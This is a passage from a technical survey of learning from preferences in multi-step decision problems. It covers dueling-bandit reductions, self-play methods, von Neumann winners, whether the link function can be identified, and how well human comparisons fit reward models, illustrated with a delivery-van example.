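The reduction is simplest if people judge only the final state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that people judge by the state of the kitchen afterwards. In this case, each player can use an algorithm for adversarial decision processes, in which the transition probabilities stay fixed but the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The method repeats the following steps for T rounds.

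1. Two copies of the algorithm each propose a policy, and each policy runs for one episode.
2. The oracle compares the two final states. Let y be 1 if the first wins and 0 if it loses.
3. The first algorithm receives y as its reward for the last step, and the second receives 1 − y. All other rewards are zero.

The method returns a mixture of the first algorithm's T policies. To use it, the learner picks one at random and follows it for a whole episode. This is Sparring with policies for multi-step problems in place of arms. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Dudík and colleagues had already run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other for one-step problems in which the learner sees some context before choosing.

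To prove that this works, suppose the regret of each algorithm is at most βT^(1−c). The first algorithm's average reward is then within β/T^c of what the best fixed policy would have earned against the second algorithm's policies. Let mix₁ and mix₂ be the two sides' mixtures. In symbols,

average reward of the first ≥ max over π of U(π, mix₂) − β/T^c.

Similarly,

average reward of the second ≥ 1 − min over π of U(mix₁, π) − β/T^c.

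The two rewards in each round add up to 1. Adding the inequalities therefore gives gap(mix₁, mix₂) ≤ 2β/T^c. Some policy always wins at least half the time against mix₂, so mix₁ can't fall below one half by more than this gap against any rival. The gap of mix₁ played against itself is at most twice as large, or 4β/T^c. Setting this equal to ε gives the number of rounds:

T = (4β/ε)^(1/c).

For S states, A actions and H steps, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm with regret of order √(S²AH³T). It then needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons and twice as many episodes. In the earlier example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, reaching a gap of 0.1 (no rival wins more than 55% of the time) takes about 50 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. P2R's bound was 650 million comparisons and 5 million episodes.

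These numbers are not directly comparable, since P2R's ε measured lost reward and its oracle judged single state-action pairs. The missing slope constant α is also less of an advantage than it seems. If there is a hidden reward and its link function is flat, a policy that loses a lot of reward may still win almost half its comparisons. To keep the lost reward below a given level, ε must shrink in proportion to α, which brings the factor 1/α² back into the bound.

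The output is a mixture of policies, so its actions can depend on which policy the learner drew at the start. Wang and colleagues show how to replace the mixture with a single policy that depends only on the current state and step. The learner runs the mixture for about SA/ε² more episodes (leaving out factors of H) and sets the new policy to match how often it took each action in each state. This at most doubles the guaranteed gap.

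The method also works for infinitely many states if the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The average reward of the last action is then linear in the same features, as the subroutine requires. With a 2023 algorithm whose regret is of order dH²T^(6/7), the bound becomes order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. Even for two features, two steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 20 trillion comparisons. The seventh power comes entirely from the subroutine's regret, not from the use of preferences. With the same reduction, an algorithm with regret proportional to T^(3/4) would replace 1/ε⁷ with 1/ε⁴, and one with regret proportional to √T would replace it with 1/ε².

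### When the whole trajectory matters

If people care about how the van drove and not just where it ended up, the reward cannot depend only on the last state and action. The state could include the whole history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues instead adapt OMLE, which gives a white-box method.

It works like P-OMLE, but with candidate win tables in place of reward functions. In each round, it picks the policy that would do best against its worst opponent under the most favourable plausible combination of transition model and win table. It then picks the opponent that would do best against this policy under the least favourable plausible combination. It runs both policies and obtains one comparison. The gap between the two predictions limits how far the first policy can be from a winner.

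With p, N and k as in the tables for OMLE, the number of episodes needed for an ε-approximate winner is of order

(pk ln N + d ln M)/ε²,

where M is now the number of candidate win tables and d is the eluder dimension of that class.

The dependence on ε is the same as for P-OMLE, but d and M can be much larger because a win table takes a pair of trajectories as input. If each trajectory has 10 features, a linear reward has 10 unknown weights, while a general table that is linear in both trajectories' features has 45, one for each pair of features. Both d and ln M grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the second term becomes about 20 times larger. The search is also harder because the method must consider every possible opponent of every policy it evaluates.

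### One player instead of two

In 2023, Wang and colleagues left open whether one can find a von Neumann winner by solving a standard single-player problem. A year later, Swamy and colleagues answered that one player is enough if it plays against itself. They observe that two identical algorithms that start from the same policy face the same problem, because swapping the sides of a comparison only swaps the winner and the loser. The two therefore make the same updates and stay identical, so there is no need to run both.

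An even shorter argument resembles the earlier one for bandits without a Condorcet winner. A policy that plays itself wins half the time, so if the algorithm has low regret, no fixed policy beats the mixture of its policies by much. More precisely, if the regret after T rounds is R, the duality gap is at most 2R/T.

In each round, the reward of a trajectory is its probability of beating a trajectory from the current policy. The result only partly answers the question because this reward changes whenever the policy does. An ordinary algorithm that finds the best policy for a fixed reward could cycle between policies. If the van now takes the motorway, the best reply is the ring road, then the back road, and then the motorway again. The average policy over time gives each route a third, and its gap stays at 0.067 however long the learner continues. The theorem therefore requires an algorithm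 that handles changing rewards. Such algorithms make small adjustments, so the average policy approaches the winner even if the current policy keeps cycling.

The main theorem assumes that after each round the learner knows how every policy would have done against the current one. To apply it to multi-step problems, Swamy and colleagues run a separate copy of Hedge for every possible history. Hedge multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated advantage. After T rounds, the gap is at most 8H√(ln A/T). They score comparisons from −1 to 1, so their gaps are twice as large as those above. With A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps, it takes about 260,000 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.2, which is equivalent to the gap of 0.1 above. But with 10 states there are about 20 million billion histories before the last step alone, and the method must compute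 exact advantages for all of them.

Swamy and colleagues prove a bound for learners that have a finite set of policies and see only the result of one comparison per round. They treat each policy as an arm and concede that the argument is "not a general reduction per se". As with the bandit reductions, all but the smallest multi-step problems have too many policies for this to be practical.

For preferences over final states, combining their idea with the construction of Wang and colleagues gives a stronger result. A single algorithm for adversarial decision processes draws two trajectories from its current policy in each round and receives a reward for the first if it wins. The short argument above applies directly, and T = (2β/ε)^(1/c) rounds are enough. This is a quarter of the two-player bound for tabular problems and 1/128 of the bound for linear problems with the 2023 subroutine. The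 algorithm's guarantee must hold even when rewards depend on its earlier choices, but the two-player version needs this too. So a single-player reduction exists in this case, though to a problem with changing rewards and not to standard reinforcement learning.

### Self-play in practice

The practical version of Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the method from Swamy and colleagues, keeps a queue of the last 10 to 100 trajectories. Each new trajectory's reward is its average result when compared with those in the queue, spread evenly over its steps. A standard algorithm such as PPO then updates the policy. Spreading the reward evenly doesn't change which policies maximize it, since the total stays the same.

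Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons. When they pooled three simulated groups with conflicting rankings of three options, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while the reward model typically led to a policy that always chose the same option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences about the direction in which it ended up. During training, the robot swept out full circles, as the von Neumann winner should on average.

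SPO was designed for cyclic preferences, so the other tests are more informative. When a true reward determined the answers, SPO learned at least as quickly as the reward model. It used 1 million oracle calls and the reward model used 2.5 million, though the experimenters hadn't tried to minimize either number. When they flipped some of the answers at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out noise across many comparisons. No people took part in these experiments, and a million answers is far more than most projects could collect from people.

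The theorem is also about the mixture of all the policies from training, whereas the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data. With cyclic preferences, a single policy from the sequence may be easy to beat. Storing and mixing thousands of versions of a large language model is unattractive, so researchers have since looked for methods, such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), whose latest policy converges by itself.

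Several of these methods change the goal slightly by penalizing each player for moving away from a reference policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the solution a regularized von Neumann winner, and again uses the symmetry of the game to consider only one player. If the reference policy chooses the dispatchers' three routes equally often and the penalty has weight 0.1, this solution takes the motorway 42.7% of the time, the back road 26.7% and the ring road 30.6%. A rival who always took the motorway would beat it 52.3% of the time. Both papers treat a complete response as a single choice, so they make self-play more practical for language models but don't settle the question for problems with many steps.

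### Long-running problems

Colaço Carr and colleagues make multi-step problems easier by having people compare single state-action pairs. In their "Markov decision contest", the process may run forever. To compare two policies, one takes a state-action pair from a random moment in each policy's long run and asks which pair is better. A policy is optimal if its average preference margin is at least zero against every other policy.

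Only the frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair therefore matters. Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Under this assumption, they prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may need to randomize. The possible visit frequencies are the solutions of a small set of linear equations, which require the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it. They can therefore find an optimal policy with a linear program that, for S states and A actions, has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints. For 10 states and 5 actions, that is 61 variables and 111 constraints, while a game table with a row for each deterministic policy would have nearly 10 million rows.

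So finding a winner is in the same broad class of computational difficulty as solving an ordinary decision process, even though rewards are only a special case of these preferences. But the linear program needs the full transition probabilities and the full preference table, so the result doesn't establish how many comparisons a learner needs. The average margin also can't express every preference about complete runs. For example, a dispatcher may dislike two late deliveries in a row more than two a week apart. That preference depends on the pattern of deliveries, which comparisons of single moments can't capture.

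### Scoring by average win rate

Another way to handle cycles is to use the Borda score, which is in effect a reward that exists for every table. An arm's Borda score is its probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from all the arms. In the dispatchers' table, the scores are 0.533 for the motorway, 0.5 for the back road and 0.467 for the ring road. Some arm always has the highest score, so the learner doesn't need to randomize. Each comparison of an arm with a random opponent gives an unbiased estimate of that arm's score.

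Its weakness is that it depends on which options are listed. If the firm adds a second, identical ring road, the motorway's score falls to 0.5, the back road's rises to 0.55, and the back road becomes the best route. The von Neumann winner would only split the ring road's 40% between the two copies.

Learning by Borda score is also more expensive. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study problems where the learner picks two of K arms in each state it visits and sees which one wins. The pair can affect the next state, and an adversary may change the preferences between episodes. With known transition probabilities, they prove that the best achievable regret over T episodes is of order

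(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors, once T is large enough for this to be below the trivial bound HT.

The lower bound comes from an example in which the good arms are evenly matched with each other and the best one differs only in beating the bad arms slightly more often, so only comparisons with bad arms help identify it. Choosing a bad arm also sends the learner to states with higher losses for the rest of the episode, so each useful comparison adds a loss proportional to H. If the best arm's advantage is ε, finding it takes about K/ε² such comparisons, for a total loss of about HK/ε². A learner that avoids them loses about ε per visit, or εn over n visits. The adversary can choose ε = (HK/n)^(1/3), which makes both losses equal to (HK)^(1/3) n^(2/3).

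In each state, the matching algorithm compares a random pair with a small probability. The two-thirds power arises for the same reason as in the rough bound for P2R, where every comparison involved a stored trajectory that might be poor. By contrast, Saha and Gaillard's √T bound for one-step problems is on regret against a fixed arm, which the learner can keep low without seeking out bad opponents. A learner judged only on its final policy can also avoid the tradeoff by making its random comparisons first.

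If the chosen pair doesn't affect the next state, the main term is smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2.2 for ten steps. Unknown transition probabilities add only terms that grow more slowly with T than the main term. The result covers comparisons of two arms in the same state. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave to future work adversarial comparisons of whole trajectories and von Neumann winners in their setting.

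## Whether the link function must be known

P2R labels a trajectory by inverting the link function, so a different link would give a different label. Nobody knows this function for real people, and developers usually assume it is logistic. Methods that look for a von Neumann winner don't need the link, but they aim to win comparisons rather than maximize reward. If a hidden reward does generate the preferences, can a learner that doesn't know the link still find the policy with the highest reward?

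### Two links that fit the same answers

Wang and colleagues prove that this can be impossible, even if the learner has narrowed the link down to two candidates. Their example has three end states, which we can think of as an early, an on-time and a late delivery. A new dispatcher prefers early to on-time 70% of the time, on-time to late 80% of the time, and early to late 90.3% of the time. Two sets of rewards fit these answers:

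| | Early | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Piecewise-linear link | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

The logistic rewards come from inverting the logistic link, which gives differences of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Their sum, 2.233, corresponds to a probability of 0.903. The other link has slope 1 for differences up to 0.3 in magnitude and slope 0.516 beyond that. It maps differences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.516 = 0.903.

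Now suppose that the motorway leads to an early delivery with probability 0.61 and a late one with probability 0.39, while the back road is always on time. The back road has value 0 under both sets of rewards. The motorway has value

- logistic: 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024
- piecewise-linear: 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005.

So the back road is better if the link is logistic, and the motorway is better if it is piecewise-linear. Asking more questions can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict the same answers to every question the learner can ask. (The printed proof puts 0.39 on the best state and 0.61 on the worst. With those weights the sure option wins under both rewards, so the two numbers appear to be the wrong way round.)

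A learner that chooses the route with the higher win rate always takes the motorway, because under either link a motorway trip beats a back-road trip with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505. This choice is wrong if the link is logistic. It is right if the link is piecewise linear, because both reward differences from the on-time delivery lie on the link's first straight piece, where the average win probability increases with the average reward.

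### How much is at stake

The loss in this example is small. If the late delivery has reward 0 and the early one has reward 1, the on-time delivery has reward 0.621 under the logistic link and 0.6 under the other. The two links therefore lead to different choices only for motorways whose chance of an early delivery lies between these numbers. If that chance is 0.61, the wrong choice lowers the expected reward by about 1% of the reward range.

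The ambiguity is much greater if the link could be any increasing function. The answers then show only that the gap between early and on-time is smaller than the gap between on-time and late, so the reward for an on-time delivery could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. For instance, rewards of 1 for early, 0.9 for on-time and 0 for late fit a link that maps reward differences of 0.1, 0.9 and 1 to preference probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903. With those rewards, even a motorway with an 85% chance of an early delivery would be worse than the back road.

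The loss from assuming the wrong link can also exceed 1%. In the original van example, with its even chance of a jam, multiplying the dispatcher's rewards by six gives 6 for early, 3 for on time, 1.2 for late and 0 for undelivered. Under the logistic link, these deliveries beat the undelivered parcel 99.8%, 95.3% and 76.9% of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes the linear link, (1 + x)/2, would assign them rewards of 0.995, 0.905 and 0.537. It would choose the back road, which it values at 0.91, over the patient motorway policy, which it values at 0.77. The true values are 3 for the back road and 3.6 for the motorway policy, so the learner loses a tenth of the reward range. With the original rewards, the same mistake would do no harm, since the logistic link is nearly straight for differences of up to 1.

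When several rewards fit, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the truth, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). The paper proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. In the example with two candidate links, the worst-case loss is 1.00% of the reward range for the back road and 1.07% for the motorway, so this rule slightly favours the back road. Choosing between them at random, with nearly equal probabilities, would halve the worst-case expected loss. The rule limits the loss but can't identify the true reward.

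### Order and distance

In a second example from Wang and colleagues, the learner knows the link exactly and still can't find the best policy. The oracle has no noise, so it always picks the better of two end states. The rewards could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or they could be 1, 0 and −0.5. A lottery with equal chances of the best and worst states is worth −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, against 0 for the sure middle state, so a wrong choice costs a sixth of the reward range. The original van had the same problem when its dispatcher answered without noise. (If a known link is nearly flat for large differences, but not completely, the learner can still measure them at a high price.)

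Both examples depend on chance. A policy's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it depends on how far apart the rewards are, not only on their order. Comparisons reveal the order under any strictly increasing link with σ(0) = 1/2, because the better trajectory wins more than half the time. To get distances from comparisons, the learner has to know how the probability of winning relates to the difference in reward.

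Knowing the link function matters much less when transitions are deterministic. Each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory from a fixed starting state, and the best policy is the one whose trajectory is preferred to all the others. The majority answer to each comparison is enough to identify that trajectory, so a learner that ranks policies by win rate can find the best policy without knowing the link function.

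Distances can still matter without chance if the oracle judges single state-action pairs. Suppose one route consists of the best step followed by the worst, and another consists of two middling steps. With the rewards from the noiseless example, the first route totals −0.5 or +0.5, and the second totals 0. Adding rewards over steps requires distances for the same reason that averaging over chance does. If the oracle compares the two complete routes instead, its answer already takes the totals into account.

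Distances also matter when the policy must stay close to a starting policy, as in language model training. The best policy then spreads its probability over several responses, and each response's share depends on how much better it is than the others.

### Learning only which way is up

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) try to avoid needing the link function by extracting less information from the comparisons. Their algorithm never estimates a reward. It adjusts a policy with d parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, by repeating the following steps.

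1. Choose a random direction and move the parameters a short distance μ along it.
2. Run the old and the new policy to produce N pairs of batches, each batch with D trajectories from one policy.
3. Ask the oracle which batch in each pair is better.
4. If the new policy wins the majority of the N comparisons, take a step in the chosen direction. Otherwise, take a step in the opposite direction.

Over a short distance, the policy's value changes almost linearly, so the sign of the change shows whether the chosen direction leads uphill. A single step may go mostly sideways, but the sideways parts cancel on average, so the average step follows the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The link function need not be known because the method uses only the sign of the change, not its size.

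The theorem assumes that the link is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric around zero, with positive slope σ′(0) there, and that the value of the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. Zhang and Ying then pick one of the policies from T rounds at random. With a suitable μ, the expected length of the gradient at this policy is at most of order

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √H/D^(1/4)),

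up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the limited number of steps, the second from noise in the vote, and the third from the randomness of the trajectories in each batch. The distance μ has to be short enough for the change in value to be nearly linear, but long enough for the oracle to notice a difference.

This guarantee is weaker than P2R's. A small gradient means that no small change would improve the policy much, but a very different policy may be far better. Bringing the bound down to ε also takes a lot of data, because T has to grow like 1/ε², and N and D each like 1/ε⁴. The algorithm then uses about 1/ε⁶ comparisons and 1/ε¹⁰ episodes, so halving ε multiplies the comparisons by 64 and the episodes by about 1,000. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

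### Who does the averaging

How can the theorem hold when Wang and colleagues proved that the problem is unsolvable? The answer is in step 3. Zhang and Ying assume that the oracle compares two batches by their average rewards, so that the first batch wins with probability

σ(average reward of the first − average reward of the second).

In the example with two candidate links, the learner could now show the dispatcher two motorway trips next to two back-road trips. If one motorway delivery is early and the other late, the motorway's average reward is −0.27 under the logistic link, which gives it a 43.3% chance of winning, and −0.05 under the piecewise-linear link, which gives it a 45% chance. Over all outcomes, the motorway batch wins 49.7% of the time under the logistic link and 50.5% under the piecewise-linear one, so the majority preference now identifies the better route under either link.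 With very large batches, the logistic figure falls to 49.4% and the piecewise-linear figure stays at 50.5%.

So two links that match on every single comparison differ on batches, and the learner can use this difference without knowing either link. The advantage is small here, because telling 49.7% from an even split takes about 100,000 answers. The missing information about distances comes from the oracle, which has to average the hidden rewards. Lazzati and Metelli treat judgments about policies and judgments about trajectories as separate kinds of feedback, and a comparison of very large batches is in effect a judgment about policies.

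It is doubtful that people can make such judgments. A dispatcher who sees records of 50 deliveries from each route might count the late ones or remember the worst one, and neither is the same as averaging a reward. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not aggregate a large batch accurately and say that smaller batches are therefore preferable, but smaller batches bring back the original problem.

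They show this with their own example. A safe action always earns 1. A gamble earns 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so it also earns 1 on average. A third action always earns 2. A policy that takes the third action 30% of the time and the gamble 70% of the time has value 1.3, yet a noiseless oracle prefers its trajectory to the safe one in only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of single comparisons. To win more than half, the policy has to take the third action more than 37.5% of the time with the noiseless oracle, or more than 27.7% under the logistic link.

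With a linear link there is no threshold, because average win probabilities depend only on average rewards, as in the early bandit reductions. A learner that knows the link is linear but not its slope can therefore rely on single comparisons even when outcomes are random.

### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with either a logistic or a linear link in the oracle. The competing methods that need a link assumed a logistic one in both cases. One of them was ZPG, an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying that also moves in random directions but inverts the assumed link to estimate the size of each improvement. The table gives the average final reward over 50 runs.

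| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The comparison with ZPG is the most informative, since the two algorithms differ mainly in how they use the link. On HalfCheetah, ZPG lost 22% of its reward when it assumed the wrong link, while Sign-SZPO lost 3%. When ZPG assumed the right link, it did slightly better than Sign-SZPO. The reward model did badly with both links, so the wrong link can't be its main problem.

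These tests provide little evidence about the impossibility result because, as Zhang and Ying point out, the robots' movements are mostly deterministic. Knowing how the trajectories rank is then nearly enough, and the algorithm did well with one trajectory per batch and one pair per update.

In the experiments, 101 simulated oracles compared each pair of trajectories, and Sign-SZPO followed the majority. This would be risky in a more random environment. If each oracle has a 60% chance of preferring one trajectory, the majority prefers it 98% of the time, so the vote acts like an oracle with a much steeper link. If the motorway in the three-state example delivers early only 55% of the time, it is worse than the back road under both sets of rewards and wins only 47.5% of single answers. But a majority of 101 answers almost always picks the better of two deliveries, so the motorway would win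 about 55% of the majority votes. Asking many people about the same pair removes the noise that carried the information about distances. Zhang and Ying describe the same tradeoff, in which a steeper link makes votes more reliable but can make it harder to tell which policy is better.

They also tested Sign-SZPO with random outcomes, on a 25-square grid where the environment replaces the chosen move with a random one half the time. With single-trajectory comparisons, Sign-SZPO roughly matched the best competitors when the link was logistic. When the link was linear, it learned faster than ZPG and ended at a similar reward. This is encouraging, but the linear link is the one for which single comparisons can't mislead. A harder test would combine a steep link with gambles that usually lose, as in their example.

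### Measuring one gap with another

We can also learn the link from the comparisons. To the example of the new dispatcher, we add a fourth end state, a very early delivery, which beats the early one 70% of the time. The early delivery also beats the on-time one 70% of the time. If the same strictly increasing link produces all the answers, equal probabilities mean equal differences in reward, so these two gaps have the same size, which we call a. We call the gap between on-time and late b.

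The very early delivery is 2a better than the on-time one. If it is preferred more than 80% of the time, then 2a is larger than b, because a difference of b corresponds to exactly 80%. Since we already know that b is larger than a, the on-time delivery must then lie between 1/2 and 2/3 on the scale from late (0) to early (1). With three states, it could lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1. More end states, with smaller gaps between them, would narrow the range further. The new state also distinguishes the two candidate links. The logistic link predicts that very early beats on-time 84.5% of the time and the piecewise-linear link predicts 85.2%, a difference that takes about 11,000 answers to detect.

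Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, turns this idea into a theorem for one-step problems such as choosing a response to a prompt. Suppose that two reward functions fit the same answers. Then some increasing function m converts every difference under the first into the corresponding difference under the second. Differences add up, since the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and so

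m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

whenever three responses have gaps u and v. In the three-state example, m turns 0.847 into 0.2, 1.386 into 0.3 and their sum into 0.5. The equation holds, but the ratios differ (0.236, 0.216 and 0.224), so the second set of rewards isn't a rescaled version of the first. With only three states there is only one such equation to satisfy. If the equation holds for every u in an interval around zero and every small v, an increasing m has to be a straight line through zero. The two reward functions then differ only in scale and in an additive constant for each prompt.

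The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply if there are at least three possible responses and the comparisons cover a rich enough set of reward differences. These conditions are plausible for a language model, which can give an enormous number of responses to a prompt, but not for a van with four possible outcomes. For the van, the learner would get a range for each reward instead of a single value.

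The argument also requires the same link for all comparisons. Kallus considers what happens if the link may vary from pair to pair, as long as equal rewards still give a preference probability of one half. A learner can then tell only which response is better, and generally can't recover how far apart the rewards are unless they have a very simple form, such as a linear one. This could be a problem when the answers come from different people, because their links may differ. More end states wouldn't help with the noiseless oracle either, since under a step function equal probabilities don't imply equal differences in reward.

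### Fitting the policy and the link together

Kallus doesn't fit a separate reward model. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed distance of a reference policy. If the measure of distance is the KL divergence, the usual choice for language models, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × e^(r/β),

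where r is the reward and β depends on the permitted distance. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the best policy makes the first e² times as likely as the second (about 7.4 times), their rewards differ by 2β. Every candidate policy thus implies a set of reward differences, up to scale. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling all the rewards also doubles β and leaves the best policy unchanged. DPO uses the same relation, but with a logistic link.

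Kallus proposes three ways to find the policy without assuming a link function. For each candidate policy, PSPO sorts the compared pairs by the reward difference the policy implies, fits the best increasing curve to the answers, and scores the policy by how well that curve fits. OSPO replaces the increasing curve with a local average of the answers at similar differences. RSPO fits no curve and favours policies that imply larger differences for pairs where the second response won than for pairs where it lost.

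PSPO converges to the best policy as the number of comparisons n grows, but the theorem gives no rate. For OSPO and RSPO, the error shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the class of policies is simple enough. For richer classes OSPO has the better guarantee. In one case that Kallus works out, the rates are n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with RSPO. If the true link is smooth enough, estimating it doesn't worsen OSPO's rate. All these results assume that the best policy belongs to the class the method searches, and that the method finds the exact optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

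In a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus started from a logistic link and gradually distorted it. At the largest distortion, a reward difference of 1 gave a win probability of only 0.56, while a difference of 2 gave 0.94. All the methods did well with the logistic link. DPO got worse as the distortion grew, and so did RSPO, whose practical version uses a logistic loss. PSPO was steadier but less accurate, and OSPO did best throughout.

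A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts, with another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again deteriorated as the link moved away from logistic, and the three new methods deteriorated less. This time RSPO was the most stable, and PSPO and OSPO were noisy. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. The experiments support the claim that a wrong link can hurt performance and that learning the link can help, but they don't measure how far real people's answers depart from the logistic link.

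Kallus's guarantees cover one-step problems with comparisons collected in advance, but a learned link could also be used in a multi-step method such as P2R. If the link's probabilities are off by at most η, the argument for P2R's label accuracy still holds, but each label can have an extra error of up to 2η/α. In the original van example, where α is 0.197, an error of one percentage point in the link could shift a label by up to about 0.1. P2R often needs labels more accurate than that, so it would need a very accurate estimate of the link.

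## Whether people's comparisons fit a reward

Besides a known link function, a utility-based reduction assumes that a person's answer depends only on the total reward of each trajectory, and that everyone who answers has the same reward in mind. If so, answers are also transitive on average, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The theorems assume all this, so we need data about people to find out whether it is true.

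### Outcomes and decisions

Many methods show people short segments of trajectories and assume that people compare the rewards collected within each segment, which is called the partial-return model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has more reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

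They propose the regret model instead, in which people judge how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones. Let V*(s) be the average future reward of the best policy from state s, and Q*(s, a) the average if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. A segment's regret is the sum of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

over its steps, and the logistic link turns the difference in regret into a probability. In the original van example, taking the back road gives up 0.1, and going home in a jam gives up 0.2.

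| Trip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early | 1 | 0 |
| Back road, on time | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Motorway, jam, late | 0.2 | 0 |
| Motorway, jam, undelivered | 0 | 0.2 |

A dispatcher who compares rewards prefers the on-time trip to the late one 57% of the time. A dispatcher who compares regrets prefers the on-time trip only 47.5% of the time, because the jam wasn't the driver's fault.

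Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted them better than the partial-return model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. But because the task had no randomness, a segment's regret is V*(start) minus the sum of the reward collected and V*(end). The data therefore can't distinguish people who judge decisions from people who add the reward collected to what they expect to happen next, as the change-in-expected-return model assumes. *SP3O*, a 2026 method, takes a middle position by assuming only that people understand where the policy they are watching tends to lead.

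These findings are a limited problem for P2R, because its oracle can compare complete trajectories from the same starting state. No reward follows the end of a complete trajectory, so the partial-return and change-in-expected-return models give the same answers for these comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for its simulated comparisons partly because summed rewards predict people's judgments of segments poorly.

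Even regret-based answers can lead P2R to the right policy. The average regret per trip is 0 for the patient motorway policy, 0.1 for the back road, and 0.1 for taking the motorway and giving up in jams. These are the amounts by which the three policies fall short of the best. This holds in general, because each step's regret is the average reward lost by taking that action. A learner that treats minus the regret as a reward therefore ranks policies correctly, if its class of reward functions includes minus the regret.

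The dispatcher must also know how the environment works. Suppose the dispatcher wrongly believes that the motorway is jammed 80% of the time. The motorway's value would then seem to be 0.36, and every trip on it would seem to have a regret of at least 0.14, so the learner would choose the back road. If the dispatcher judged only outcomes, the learner could count the jams itself.

People also may not share the designer's reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot movement, with each segment's score displayed above it. In some kinds of comparison, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower score, since a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. This result is consistent with people summing rewards, because the volunteers may have been summing a different reward.

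### Steering people towards a model

If people don't follow the preference model a learner assumes, one can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the latter in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first taught every subject the rewards of a delivery game: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Subjects then compared 35 to 50 pairs of short segments. The learning algorithm received only their answers, not the rewards.

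They tried three ways of steering people. The first displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. The second trained people to calculate one of these quantities, and a follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new game. The third and mildest changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". A final experiment added tunnels with random exits and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage answers that fit the change-in-expected-return model.

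| Method | Target | Subjects (steered/control) | Answers closer to target? | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Better |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | No difference | Better |
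| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, random exits | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, random exits | Regret | 10/10 | No clear change | Mixed |

The display had a clear effect, but it requires knowing the reward in advance, so it can't help in practice. Training is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. The untrained control group in that experiment followed the regret model more closely than the steered group followed the partial-return model.

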